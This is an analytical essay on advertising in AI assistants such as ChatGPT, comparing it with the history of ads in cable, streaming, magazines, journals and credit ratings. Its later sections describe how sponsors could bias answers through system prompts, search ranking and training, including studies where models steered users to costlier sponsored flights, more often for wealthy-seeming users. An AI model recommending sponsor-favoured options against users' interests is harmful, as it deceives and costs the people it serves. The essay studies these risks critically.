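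The cable company pays each channel in its standard package a monthly sum per household, and advertisers pay the channel to reach viewers. In 2024 Warner Bros. Discovery's networks, which include CNN and TNT, received more than $10 billion from distributors and roughly $7 billion from ads. A household that disliked the new ads on Nickelodeon could stop paying for the channel only by dropping the whole package, so Nickelodeon risked little by adding them.

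Satellite radio moved away from advertising for a time. XM began in 2001 at $9.95 a month, with commercials on about half its music channels. Sirius began the next year at $12.95, with no commercials on its music channels, and XM dropped its own in early 2004 to match. The two merged in 2008, and the music channels on their main plans still carry no commercials, though news, talk and sports channels do. Subscribers pay Sirius XM about $6 billion a year for satellite radio, while advertising on that service brings in less than $200 million, so the company has a strong reason to protect the fees. Its cheaper plan, SiriusXM Play, puts ads on music channels for people who would otherwise pay nothing or leave.

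Netflix made the clearest promise not to carry ads. In July 2019 it told shareholders that being ad-free was a deep part of its brand, and that if they read speculation to the contrary, they should "be confident that this is false". *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, by Simon, reports that Reed Hastings, then Netflix's chief executive, called advertising "exploitation" in 2020. *Ads in Chats* (Marschall, 2026) quotes him saying that Netflix wanted to be a "safe respite" for its viewers. After Netflix lost 200,000 subscribers in the first quarter of 2022, Hastings said he was open to a cheaper plan with ads. The plan went on sale in the United States that November for $6.99 a month.

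Netflix didn't immediately make existing ad-free subscribers watch ads, but avoiding them quickly became more expensive. At first, the cheapest ad-free plan cost $9.99 a month, $3 more than the new plan with ads. In July 2023, Netflix closed that ad-free plan to new American customers, whose cheapest ad-free option was then $15.49. By January 2025, the difference between the plan with ads and the cheapest ad-free plan had grown to $10. In Ji and colleagues' model, ad-free users pay more once advertising becomes profitable, and Netflix's prices fit this prediction better than ChatGPT's do. But Netflix was also spending more on programmes and sport during those years, so advertising can't explain the whole increase.

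A company might prefer customers who see ads because they can bring in more money. In April 2023, Netflix told shareholders that each American member on its $6.99 ad plan brought in more, counting both the fee and the ads, than a member on the $15.49 ad-free plan. The ads must therefore have earned more than $8.50 per member a month. That didn't last, because the audience grew faster than Netflix could sell ads to it. Its 2025 ad revenue of $1.5 billion, divided among the 94 million monthly viewers it reported that May, comes to about $1.33 a month for each, although that includes many countries where advertising is cheaper.

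Amazon added ads to a subscription people already had. When it added video to its Prime delivery subscription in 2011, it advertised "commercial-free" streaming at no extra cost. From 29 January 2024, American members saw ads in films and series unless they paid an extra $2.99 a month. The price of Prime stayed the same, and some subscribers sued. In October 2024, Kelly Day, who ran Prime Video's international business, told the *Financial Times* that fewer people had cancelled than the company expected. By June 2025, *Adweek* reported, ads had increased from about 2–3.5 minutes an hour to 4–6 minutes.

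Prime members pay for fast delivery as well as television, so a member who cancels because of the ads loses both. The subscription suggests that a household has money, and it also connects the household's viewing to its shopping, so Amazon can tell advertisers what its viewers buy.

ChatGPT Go has followed both routes. For Americans, who could know about the ads from the start, it resembles Netflix's ad plan. But according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, Go had already launched in 171 countries since August 2025, before the first ads. Those countries almost certainly include many of the 89 where OpenAI now shows ads. Where the two groups overlap, anyone who subscribed to Go before the announcement and stayed was, like a Prime member in 2024, paying for a plan to which the company later added ads.

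### What kept some paid media free of ads

HBO has run its main television channel without commercials since 1972, even as ads spread across the rest of cable. It sold uninterrupted films to people whose other channels had frequent ad breaks. Customers also paid for HBO separately and could cancel it without losing anything else, so commercials would have driven subscribers away. But its streaming service, HBO Max, added a cheaper plan with ads in 2021. Since October 2025, the cheapest American plan without ads has cost $18.49 a month, compared with $10.99 with ads.

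The difference between HBO and Nickelodeon also applies to AI subscriptions. A person who dislikes ads on ChatGPT Plus can cancel and lose only ChatGPT's paid features. Google's AI Pro includes storage for photos and email as well as a better model, so canceling it means moving files. If this were the only consideration, Google could add ads to a paid assistant with less risk than OpenAI could.

*Consumer Reports*, an American magazine and website that tests products, has refused advertising since its founding in 1936. Its publisher is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders asking for the extra revenue. It buys the cars and washing machines it tests from ordinary shops. People pay for its ratings because they trust that manufacturers haven't paid for them, and selling a page to a carmaker would damage that trust.

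*Consumer Reports* has refused ads for ninety years, but its website earns commissions when readers follow some of its links and buy from a shop. It says that this money supports its nonprofit work and that its ratings are independent, but the shops that pay the commissions are still sponsors.

*Reader's Digest* is a warning against relying on readers to keep ads out. The American edition carried no ads for its first 33 years. Facing losses in the 1950s, the publisher asked readers whether they would rather pay more or accept advertising. About four in five chose advertising, and ads began in 1955. The respondents were paying subscribers to an ad-free magazine, but most of them weren't willing to pay a few cents more to keep it ad-free. Forrester's poll of chatbot users found much the same preference.

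Some companies have also dropped advertising after trying it. Simon notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, abandoned ads entirely. XM removed them from its music channels. Dissatisfied customers of both companies could easily switch to a rival, as ChatGPT's subscribers can.

### Do advertisers prize ChatGPT's paying users?

If advertisers treat payment as proof of an audience's worth for AI companies, as they did for magazines, they should value ChatGPT's subscribers more than its free users. The closest evidence so far concerns income. For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on 5 August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran 91 simulated accounts designed to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations, based on 335 prompts, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers,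 according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads. For every $1,000 of extra median household income, the odds of seeing one fell by about 2%. *Odds* are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The effect compounds, so the odds are about 18% lower in a neighbourhood $10,000 richer and about 64% lower in one $50,000 richer. If accounts in one neighbourhood saw an ad in 4% of conversations, accounts in a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would see one in about 1.5%. The published ratio of 0.98 is rounded and could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, so the drop in odds at $50,000 could be anywhere from 53% to 72%.

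The researchers found no statistically significant link between ads and race, but cautioned that they had too few accounts to settle the question. They also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers.

For several reasons, the audit can't show which audiences advertisers value, though its income result seems to count against the idea that they want wealthy people. The result also seems at odds with Tom's Guide's *The first brands advertising in ChatGPT*, which guessed early on, from the brands themselves, that they were targeting college-educated, upper-middle-income households.

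*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) covers people who see ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers, Free and Go. It doesn't compare them with Plus or Pro subscribers, who see no ads for the audit to count. Its income result also compares neighbourhoods rather than plans, so free users in rich suburbs and Go subscribers in poor ones would obscure any difference that payment made.

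The number of ads an audience sees is also a poor measure of what that audience is worth. Suppose advertisers pay $60 per thousand views to reach a richer user, who sees two ads a month, and $20 to reach a poorer user, who sees four. OpenAI then earns 12 cents a month from the richer user and 8 cents from the poorer one. Lurie and colleagues recorded which ads appeared, but only OpenAI and its advertisers know what each one cost.

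The cause of the gap is unexplained. Communicate lists several possible causes, including differences in the accounts' conversations, in advertisers' targeting and in the value placed on particular audiences. The topic of a conversation clearly makes a large difference to how often ads appear. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* found that ads followed 6.7% of prompts about games and 17.8% of prompts about home and garden. Evertune, which sells marketing services, chose prompts in 12 categories, so its overall rate isn't comparable with the audit's rate of about 28 ads per thousand conversations. If the simulated residents of richer areas talked about different topics, that alone could account for some of the gap.

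The audit is a good baseline for how ChatGPT distributes ads, and OpenAI should explain the audit's finding about income. To test certification, researchers would need to vary the payment itself. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok, offers a model for part of this. It used 24 automated accounts to compare the ads shown on cheaper and more expensive phones, with phone price as a proxy for income. Researchers could use the same design to compare pairs of ChatGPT accounts with the same location and conversations, one on Free and one on Go.

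Payment may be a weaker signal for ChatGPT than it was for magazines. Recon Analytics (2026) surveyed nearly 25,000 Americans who mainly use ChatGPT's free plan. Those who used it several times a day said they would pay $11.80 a month on average, against $4.92 for those who used it a few times a month. So willingness to pay goes with attention, as the audit bureau's founders would have expected. But OpenAI can already see how often people use ChatGPT and what they ask about, which makes it more like a trade magazine that knows its readers' job titles than a newspaper that knows only their addresses. And 18% of those who used it several times a day said they would never pay, so an advertiser who bought only subscribers would miss some of the most attentive people.

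A Go subscription doesn't reliably show that the user is paying. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indian users a year of Go free, and under the old half-price rule the audit bureau wouldn't have counted those subscriptions as paid. An advertiser who cared about payment would want to know how many Go users were paying, and how much.

Magazine advertisers also relied on subscriptions because they couldn't tell which readers bought their products. An advertiser who pays for ChatGPT ads only when users click needs less assurance in advance that the audience is valuable. If subscribers do buy more, advertisers will bid more to reach people like them, whether or not OpenAI tells them who subscribes. Search Engine Journal, citing media buyers who spoke to Digiday, gave a single launch price rather than separate rates for Free and Go. If advertisers paid more for a click from a Go subscriber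 than for the same click from a similar free user, that would be the first real sign that they value the fact that someone subscribes.

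## Whether advertisers sway content that readers pay for

Around 2000, mutual fund companies spent about $22 million a year on ads in *Money*, an American personal finance magazine. *Money* also published an annual list of 100 recommended funds. Subscribers paid for that advice, but if advertising affected which funds made the list, paying did not protect them from advertisers' influence.

A publication usually makes one edition for all its readers. If an editor adds an advertiser's fund to a list of recommended funds, or drops an article that would annoy a carmaker, subscribers get the same altered content as people who read the publication for free in a waiting room. A second edition without these favours would cost money to produce, and anyone who compared the two could see what advertisers had gained. Subscribers therefore can't avoid the favours by paying, though income from readers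 can make a publisher less willing to grant them.

How much subscription revenue discourages a magazine from favouring advertisers depends on whether readers would notice. Suppose a magazine has 500,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a year, and an advertiser will spend an extra $400,000 if the magazine recommends its product. The favour is profitable unless at least 20,000 subscribers, or 4%, notice and cancel. If a subscription cost $100, the magazine would lose money if more than 0.8% cancelled. If readers can't detect the favour, the magazine loses no subscription revenue at either price.

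Advertisers can influence a newspaper's coverage without asking for anything. A newspaper that runs many car ads earns less if its readers stop buying cars, so it has a reason to play down a safety recall even if no carmaker complains. Direct pressure is also common. In surveys, 70–90% of American newspaper editors said advertisers had pressured them. The vast majority also said they didn't give in, but editors who did might not admit it.

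### Fund recommendations in five publications

Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, compared fund recommendations with advertising in three personal finance magazines and two national newspapers from 1997 to 2002. In an average year, 84% of the fund companies that had spent more than $1 million on ads in *Money* had at least one fund on its list of recommended funds, against 7% of those that had spent nothing. Heavy advertisers run more funds, which explains part of this gap. An individual fund had a 3.0% chance of making the list if its company was a heavy advertiser, and a 1.3% chance if its company had not advertised in the magazine.

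Good funds might advertise more, so Reuter and Zitzewitz controlled for each fund's past returns, fees, size and rating from the research firm Morningstar, as well as its company's total ad spending. After these adjustments, an extra $1 million of advertising in *Money* raised a fund's chance of a recommendation from about 0.5% to 0.7%. The same amount doubled the chance in *SmartMoney*, from 0.2% to 0.4%, and more than doubled it in *Kiplinger's Personal Finance*, from a lower base. Reuter and Zitzewitz then estimated which funds each magazine would have picked if advertising had made no difference.

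| Publication | Share of its ad revenue from mutual funds | Estimated share of recommendations that advertising changed |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.1% | No effect found |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.8% | No effect found |
| *Money* | 15% | 8–9% |
| *SmartMoney* | 16% | 22% |
| *Kiplinger's* | 28% | 23% |

All five publications charged their readers, so a subscription fee can't explain why three showed bias and two didn't.

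The advertising wasn't randomly assigned, so some unmeasured quality of the funds could still explain part of the result. That is less likely because companies that started advertising in *Money* in the six months before the list came out were more likely to appear on it than companies that didn't. The *Wall Street Journal* result is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the column mostly reported news about funds and seldom recommended any.

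The bias may have arisen without any editor ordering it. A former reporter at one of the magazines described searching a database for eligible funds, then choosing among them partly by whether a senior person was available to quote. When large advertisers visited the magazine's offices, they made a point of meeting reporters.

Readers lost little from the bias itself, because the funds that advertising put on the lists went on to earn about as much as the funds they displaced. But the magazines gave a lot of weight to past returns and little to fees, and for *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney*, picking the cheapest funds would have beaten the average fund. Reuter and Zitzewitz treat this weighting as a legitimate difference of opinion about how to choose funds. They acknowledge that it may also have suited advertisers, since readers who care mainly about fees would ignore ads for expensive funds.

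If so, the magazines were favouring fund companies as a group, and comparing advertisers with non-advertisers couldn't reveal it. An assistant could similarly help everyone who sells mattresses, without preferring a brand, if it answered every complaint about a sagging mattress with advice on which new one to buy and never suggested putting a $30 board under the old one.

Refusing ads didn't guarantee good advice either. The American stock funds that *Consumer Reports* recommended did worse than similar funds by 0.13 percentage points a month, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for risk.

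### Stories that never ran

Sceptical readers can question a biased recommendation because it appears in print, but they have no chance to question an editor's decision not to publish an article.

Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin (1992), in *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking*, studied 99 American magazines over 25 years between 1959 and 1986. In a given year, magazines without cigarette ads had an 11.9% chance of publishing an article on the risks of smoking, compared with 8.3% for magazines with them. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the magazines, they could not rule out chance as the reason for this gap. The gap was clearer among women's magazines, at 11.7% without cigarette ads and 5.0% with them. The adjusted odds of covering the risks were 87% lower for women's magazines with cigarette ads than for those without, though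 the true reduction could plausibly be from 31% to 98%.

The share of ad revenue a magazine got from cigarettes was a better predictor of whether it covered the risks of smoking than whether it ran any cigarette ads. Warner and colleagues found that a magazine with the average share, 6%, was 38% less likely to cover the risks than one with no cigarette ads. Each extra percentage point had three times the effect in women's magazines that it had in others. Some of this link may not be due to advertisers' influence, because editors who thought smoking was harmless might both accept the ads and see no need for the articles.

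Car owners want to know about recalls, while manufacturers would prefer silence, so recall coverage makes it easier to separate what readers want from what advertisers want. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) examined American newspapers' coverage of recalls from 2000 to 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that advertised with them, especially when the defect was severe. Competition from other newspapers for readers reduced this bias, but competition from online platforms for advertising made it worse. The study also found suggestive evidence that reduced coverage led to more road deaths.

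*Negative Shocks and Advertising Strategy*, a study of Chinese newspapers, reports a similar pattern for corporate misconduct. Coverage fell for heavy advertisers relative to lighter ones, and competition between newspapers again weakened the effect. The effect was stronger when the misconduct happened outside the newspaper's own area. That makes sense if editors worry about readers noticing missing coverage, because readers are more likely to have heard about local misconduct already.

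Advertising may also affect the tone of published stories. Rice Business describes work by Alexander Butler and Umit Gurun, who counted negative financial words in company news. Local newspapers used fewer such words when covering local companies than when covering companies elsewhere, and the companies' spending on local ads explained part of the difference.

Outlets can also favour a sponsor by attacking its competitors. *The Austrian political advertisement scandal* examines an alleged deal in which the politician Sebastian Kurz steered government advertising to the tabloid OE24 in return for good coverage. Kurz denies wrongdoing. After 2016, OE24 gave him far more attention than comparable outlets did, and its coverage of his rivals became more negative, though its coverage of him didn't become more positive.

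### Wine magazines and medical journals

Two American wine publications that charge readers allow a direct comparison, because *Wine Spectator* sells advertising and *Wine Advocate* refuses it. The Wine Economist's *Do Advertised Wines Get Higher Ratings?* (2009) reports on a study by Jonathan Reuter, one of the two economists behind the fund research, and concludes that advertised wines do not get higher ratings. *Wine Spectator* gave advertisers' wines an average of 87.50 points out of 100 and other wines 87.58.

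Those averages don't account for the possibility that the advertisers' wines were worse to begin with. When Reuter used *Wine Advocate*'s scores as a measure of quality, *Wine Spectator* rated advertisers' wines just under one point higher than other wines. Some or all of this small difference may reflect the tasters' preferences. *Wine Spectator* says that its critics taste blind, which would make it hard for them to favour an advertiser. The magazine can still choose which wines to taste again, but Reuter found only weak evidence that this helped advertisers. He also found that advertisers were no more likely to win awards than other producers whose wines had the same scores.

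Medical journals in Germany differed far more. Of eleven journals popular with family doctors in 2007, some were free and funded entirely by advertising, one had both subscribers and ads, and some were funded by subscriptions alone. Raters scored their articles on nine expensive, heavily promoted drugs or types of drug whose value was in dispute, from −2 (strongly against using the drug) to +2 (strongly in favour). Articles in the free journals averaged 1.90, and those in the subscription-only journals averaged −1.03. The raters weren't told which journal each article came from, though they learned to recognise some by their style.

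The journal with both subscribers and ads averaged 0.86, closer to the free journals than to the ones without ads. It is the most relevant case for a plan like ChatGPT Go, but it published only seven of the articles, too few to show much. Comparing the free journals with the subscription-only ones gives better evidence, since they published 256 and 34 articles. Doctors who distrust drug companies may prefer to write for journals without ads, so funding may not explain the whole gap.

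Individual ads mattered less than the source of a journal's income. Only two of the free journals were clearly more likely to recommend a drug in issues that carried an ad for it. Articles in the free journals praised nearly all the drugs, whether or not ads for them ran alongside.

### Who pays for a bond rating

All these publications chose their own mix of revenue from readers and advertisers, so other differences between them could explain the results. Credit ratings offer a cleaner test because one rating company changed who paid it.

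A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, borrowers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, and both agencies often rated the same bond. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

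When investors paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging borrowers instead, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category and no longer differed from Moody's. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered a borrower's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the borrower about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

Ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in higher fees, or where the borrower had more need of a better rating. If S&P had become more optimistic about bonds in general, its other ratings should have risen too. This was only one switch by one company half a century ago, but it is the most direct evidence here that a change in who pays can change a judgment.

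Credit ratings can be biased even when investors pay for them, because investors can also want flattering ratings. American insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, and regulators use credit ratings to decide how much. An insurer needs $1.30 of capital for every $100 of bonds just above the "investment grade" line, but $4.60 for every $100 just below it. Insurers also like bonds that pay high interest, so a generous rating on a high-interest bond is useful to them even if it is wrong.

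*Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) compares ratings from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, with ratings from Moody's, which borrowers pay. From 2013 to 2015, Egan-Jones gave better ratings to bonds with higher yields than to otherwise similar bonds, especially near the investment-grade line. Moody's did not. Higher yields usually mean higher risk, so an agency with no reason to please investors should, if anything, have rated those bonds lower.

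A person choosing a mattress for herself has no reason to want a wrong answer. If she pays for the advice and can tell when it is bad, her payment encourages honest advice better than an insurer's does.

### Why some publications resisted

Zepke and Pollach, in *Advertiser bias in business news*, call the evidence on advertiser influence ambiguous, and the results vary a lot between publications. Much of the variation corresponds to how heavily a publication depended on the industry it covered. Among the five publications that recommended funds, only the three that relied most on fund ads showed bias. Magazines with more cigarette ad revenue published less about smoking, and S&P raised its ratings where it expected high fees.

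The effect of reputation is harder to assess. The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* had more prestige to lose than the personal finance magazines, but they also got less of their revenue from fund ads. Five publications are too few to show which of these differences protected their readers. S&P's ratings were worth buying only because investors trusted them, yet they still rose when borrowers started paying, so a good reputation is not enough by itself.

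Reputation protects readers only when they can find out that a publication has misled them. A wine drinker can check a review by tasting the wine or looking up a rival critic's score, but fund recommendations are much harder to check. Even with seven years of data and about 500 recommendations each from *Money* and *Kiplinger's*, Reuter and Zitzewitz could measure the funds' yearly performance only to within a percentage point or two. A subscriber who bought three of the funds could not realistically have judged the magazine's advice.

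### How AI assistants compare

OpenAI depends very little on any one advertiser. If its $3 billion annual rate of ad revenue came evenly from the 100,000 advertisers it reported in October, each would bring in $30,000 a year, as much as 125 Plus subscribers. Some advertisers spend far more, but OpenAI would still be foolish to risk a scandal among subscribers to please an ordinary advertiser.

A whole industry could have more influence than a single advertiser. Cigarette companies provided only 6% of the average magazine's ad revenue, and coverage of smoking still suffered. Travel companies or online shops could easily account for more than 6% of ChatGPT's ad revenue. Travel companies compete with one another, but they all gain when an assistant treats a vague wish for a break as the start of a hotel booking. If OpenAI came close to its 2030 advertising goal, it would also have much more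 to lose by disappointing advertisers.

Competition could reduce or increase advertisers' influence, and it did both at newspapers. Users can easily switch to Claude, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep ChatGPT's answers honest. But OpenAI also competes with Google for advertisers, and newspapers became more protective of carmakers when they had to compete with online platforms for ad money.

The biggest disadvantage of assistants compared with magazines is that it is harder to check them for advertiser influence. *Money* printed the same list for everyone, and libraries kept copies, so researchers could study it years later. An assistant's answers are private, and they vary with the wording of the question and what the assistant has stored about the user. A subscriber who asks for a hotel in Lisbon doesn't know which hotels the assistant offered other people, and she is even less likely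 to notice a warning that it left out. Researchers who study assistants do have one advantage over those who study magazines, because they can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times.

A magazine also usually needs its writers and editors to cooperate in favouring an advertiser, and they can refuse, resign or tell a rival publication. Many journalists accept lower pay than they could earn elsewhere because they value independent work. At an AI company, a small group could change how a model handles shopping questions, which would affect millions of answers without anyone having to agree to each one.

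If every plan uses the same model and instructions, a change that favours sponsors reaches Plus subscribers, just as an altered list reached *Money*'s subscribers. But unlike a magazine publisher, an AI company can cheaply produce a separate version for subscribers. With that version, it could protect them from sponsors' influence, or charge sponsors more to influence the people with the most to spend.

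## How sponsors could influence a paid assistant's answers

Suppose a ChatGPT Plus subscriber with a sore back asks for a mattress under $800, and the reply lists three. She sees no ad, but a mattress company's money could still have affected their order through the assistant's instructions, search results or training, none of which she can see.

### From the question to the answer

The company gives the model behind the assistant a set of instructions before the user's question. These instructions, called the *system prompt*, set the assistant's tone and explain which tools it can use. This is the easiest place to favour a sponsor, because one added sentence asking the assistant to prefer certain shops would affect every product question from then on. The company could delete that sentence a week later without users seeing either change.

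To answer a question about products, the assistant often searches the web or a catalogue of goods. A search for mattresses, for example, finds far more than the model can use, so other software ranks them and passes on the top few. A sponsor could pay to move a mattress from twentieth place to third, or the catalogue could leave out shops that don't pay. The model could then compare the mattresses it received fairly and still give bad advice, because the best one wasn't among them. Sponsors' money can also influence this selection through commissions and outside tools.

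The model then writes the reply based on its training, which starts with a huge amount of text and later uses examples and ratings that reflect which replies the company wants. A sponsor could pay to have flattering articles included in that text, or the company could give higher ratings to replies that lead to a sale. If the model learned a preference this way, there would be no written instruction for anyone to find.

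On an ad-supported plan, the last step may be to show an ad with the reply. An ad-free plan removes that step. It may also remove other sponsor influence, depending on how much of the system subscribers share with other users.

| Where a payment could enter | What it could change | Does an ad-free plan close this route? |
|---|---|---|
| An ad below the reply | Which brands the user sees | Yes |
| An ad written into the reply | The wording of the reply | Yes, if the company counts it as an ad |
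| The system prompt | Which brands the assistant favours and how it describes them | Only if subscribers' instructions leave sponsors out |
| Search and ranking | Which products the model can compare | Only if payments don't affect subscribers' results |
| Training text and ratings | The model's general preferences | Only if subscribers get a model trained without them |

### OpenAI's separate ad system

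OpenAI held early talks about ads that could appear within or alongside ChatGPT's responses, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships*, which cited The Information. An ad within a response is the most direct form of sponsor influence, because the payment changes the text. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) treats this mainly as the engineering problem of keeping ads relevant as a conversation shifts without slowing the reply. It also notes that companies must mark where the ads are. An earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), concluded that personalised ads inside a chatbot's replies could increase manipulation and make the replies less neutral.

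OpenAI put its ads below the reply. It described the system in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, published on its *Engineering* page on 21 October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains how the system works.

The ad system first turns the conversation into search queries and *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what the conversation is about. It uses both to find ads that might fit. A language model trained for this job then uses the chat to select candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system interprets what a user wants over several turns, so a remark about back pain could still affect which ads are selected a few messages later. According to OpenAI's help pages, advertisers can also supply "context hints".

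The system checks each candidate ad for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, and filters ads by the advertiser's targeting and budget. An auction tool, rather than the language model, then selects the ad and sets the price the advertiser pays. A final check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

EconoTimes reports that ChatGPT's advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes its replies, so an advertising failure doesn't delay an answer. Outside advertising firms don't get access to the replies. In May, Benji Shomair, a vice-president at OpenAI, told The AI Ad Economy that these firms supply budgets, bids and ad material, while OpenAI makes every decision about delivery (*OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With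 Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes the same division of work in OpenAI's later deals with two companies that sell ad space.

If the system works as OpenAI describes, a mattress company can't change a reply by winning the auction for the ad space beneath it. That rules out the simplest kind of sponsor influence, even on the free plan.

An ad could still affect the next reply if ChatGPT could read it as part of the conversation. A user who asked "which of these is best?" might then get an answer that took the ad into account. EconoTimes doesn't cover this. Keeping ads out of the model's context by default would prevent it, except when a user deliberately asks about an ad.

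The separation has a more basic limit, because the ad system still receives information from the conversation. ChatGPT's replies therefore affect which ads OpenAI can sell, even if the ads don't affect the replies. Suppose OpenAI earns $2 per click, and users click on 2% of ads under replies that list products but 1% of ads under replies that suggest a repair. Over 100 million replies with ads, listing products would bring in $2 million more. OpenAI could earn that money by changing how ChatGPT answers, without connecting the two systems or helping any particular advertiser.

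OpenAI promises more than to keep its code separate. Asad Awan, its head of monetisation, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model" of ChatGPT, according to Axios. This would rule out training the model to suit advertisers. OpenAI also promises to optimise answers for what is most helpful to the user. But someone at OpenAI has to decide whether a list of mattresses is more helpful than advice on fixing an old mattress, and outsiders can't see how they decide. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users without access to the training data or process can't check whether OpenAI has tuned the responses to favour a product.

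As of December 2026, nobody appears to have shown that a sponsor's payment changed any of ChatGPT's answers. In their audit, Lurie and colleagues found the ads clearly separate from the answers, but we can't tell from that separation on the screen how OpenAI trained the model.

The boundary between independent and sponsored answers may become harder to see. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published on 16 September, announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation within ChatGPT with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. Users on ad-free plans shouldn't come across these agents, since they open from ads. Everyone else will be able to move with one click from an assistant that is supposed to answer independently to one that a business sponsors. Awan also told The AI Ad Economy that OpenAI wants its ads to be "very native", both in how they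 look and in how they fit into conversations.

### Training with advertisers in mind

Companies refine a model by having people, or another model, compare possible replies, then training it to produce more of the preferred kind. If a company also counted clicks and purchases as signs of a good reply, answers that named products would score better on average, and the model would gradually produce more of them. This would happen even if no employee named a sponsor or intended to mislead anyone.

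The pixels on advertisers' websites already give OpenAI some of the information that such training would need, but there is no evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on it. A firm rule against doing so would protect subscribers more than keeping the ad system separate does, because the rule would apply to the model they use.

Large models are expensive to train, so a company has good reason to offer the same one on several plans. Subscribers would then get any changes made to it with advertisers in mind. A separate model for subscribers would help only if its training data was also free of sponsor influence. Companies often train one model on text generated by another, and the model being trained can pick up the other's preferences from that text.

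A preference can even pass from one model to another through text unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. The effect largely vanished when the two models had been trained from different base models.

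An AI company could easily build its free and paid models from the same base model. Suppose the free model had come to favour a hotel chain, and the company trained the paid model on the free model's solutions to maths problems. The paid model might still pick up the preference, even if the company removed every mention of hotels from those solutions. This is speculative, because Cloud and colleagues introduced the preferences deliberately and studied favourite animals and trees, not brands. But their work suggests that a company can't prove its paid model is free of sponsors' influence just by searching the training text for their names.

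### Models told to favour dearer flights

The system prompt is the easiest route to test, because researchers can write one themselves. In the experiments below, researchers told or at least encouraged the models to favour sponsors. The results show what such instructions can do and how hard they are to notice, but they aren't evidence that any AI company gives them to its assistant.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt included a suggestion to prioritise airlines that paid the booking company a commission. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much and was no better. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time, so a model's bias towards a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

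Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The models treated users worse when they seemed rich. Wu and colleagues signalled wealth through details such as the user's occupation. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed rich and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Having the models reason before answering raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for users who seemed rich and lowered it by 9 points for those who seemed poor, though the decrease could be due to chance.

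An extra $700 hurts a rich traveller less, but she still gains nothing from paying it. The finding matters for paid plans because a subscription is a sign that the user has money. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether models treat subscribers differently. But an assistant often has other clues to a user's income, such as her job or the holidays she plans, and the same instruction could lead it to recommend more expensive products to her than to a student on the free plan.

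To separate the user's interest from the company's, the researchers repeated the test with stated levels of wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and commissions of 1%, 10% or 20%. They modelled the chance that a model recommends the sponsored flight as

P = σ(α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γ r c_s).

Here c_s is the price of the sponsored flight, c_n the price of the other one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter α is the model's general leaning towards sponsors, β measures how much the model responds to the user's loss, and γ measures how much it responds to the commission.

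If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, the $750 difference is 37.5% of the wealth of someone with $2,000 and less than 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. The commission on the $1,350 flight is $13.50 at 1% and $270 at 20%. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the extra cost was a large share of the user's wealth. Their recommendations changed less consistently with the size of the commission, partly because many models already favoured the sponsor so often that the rate could barely rise. In this setting, the suggestion alone accounted for much of the effect, so a sponsor wouldn't have needed to pay a high commission to benefit.

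Some recommendations made little sense even as a way to sell tickets. On average, the models recommended the more expensive ticket in 21.4% of trials when the user could afford only the cheaper one, and in 31.5% when the user could afford neither.

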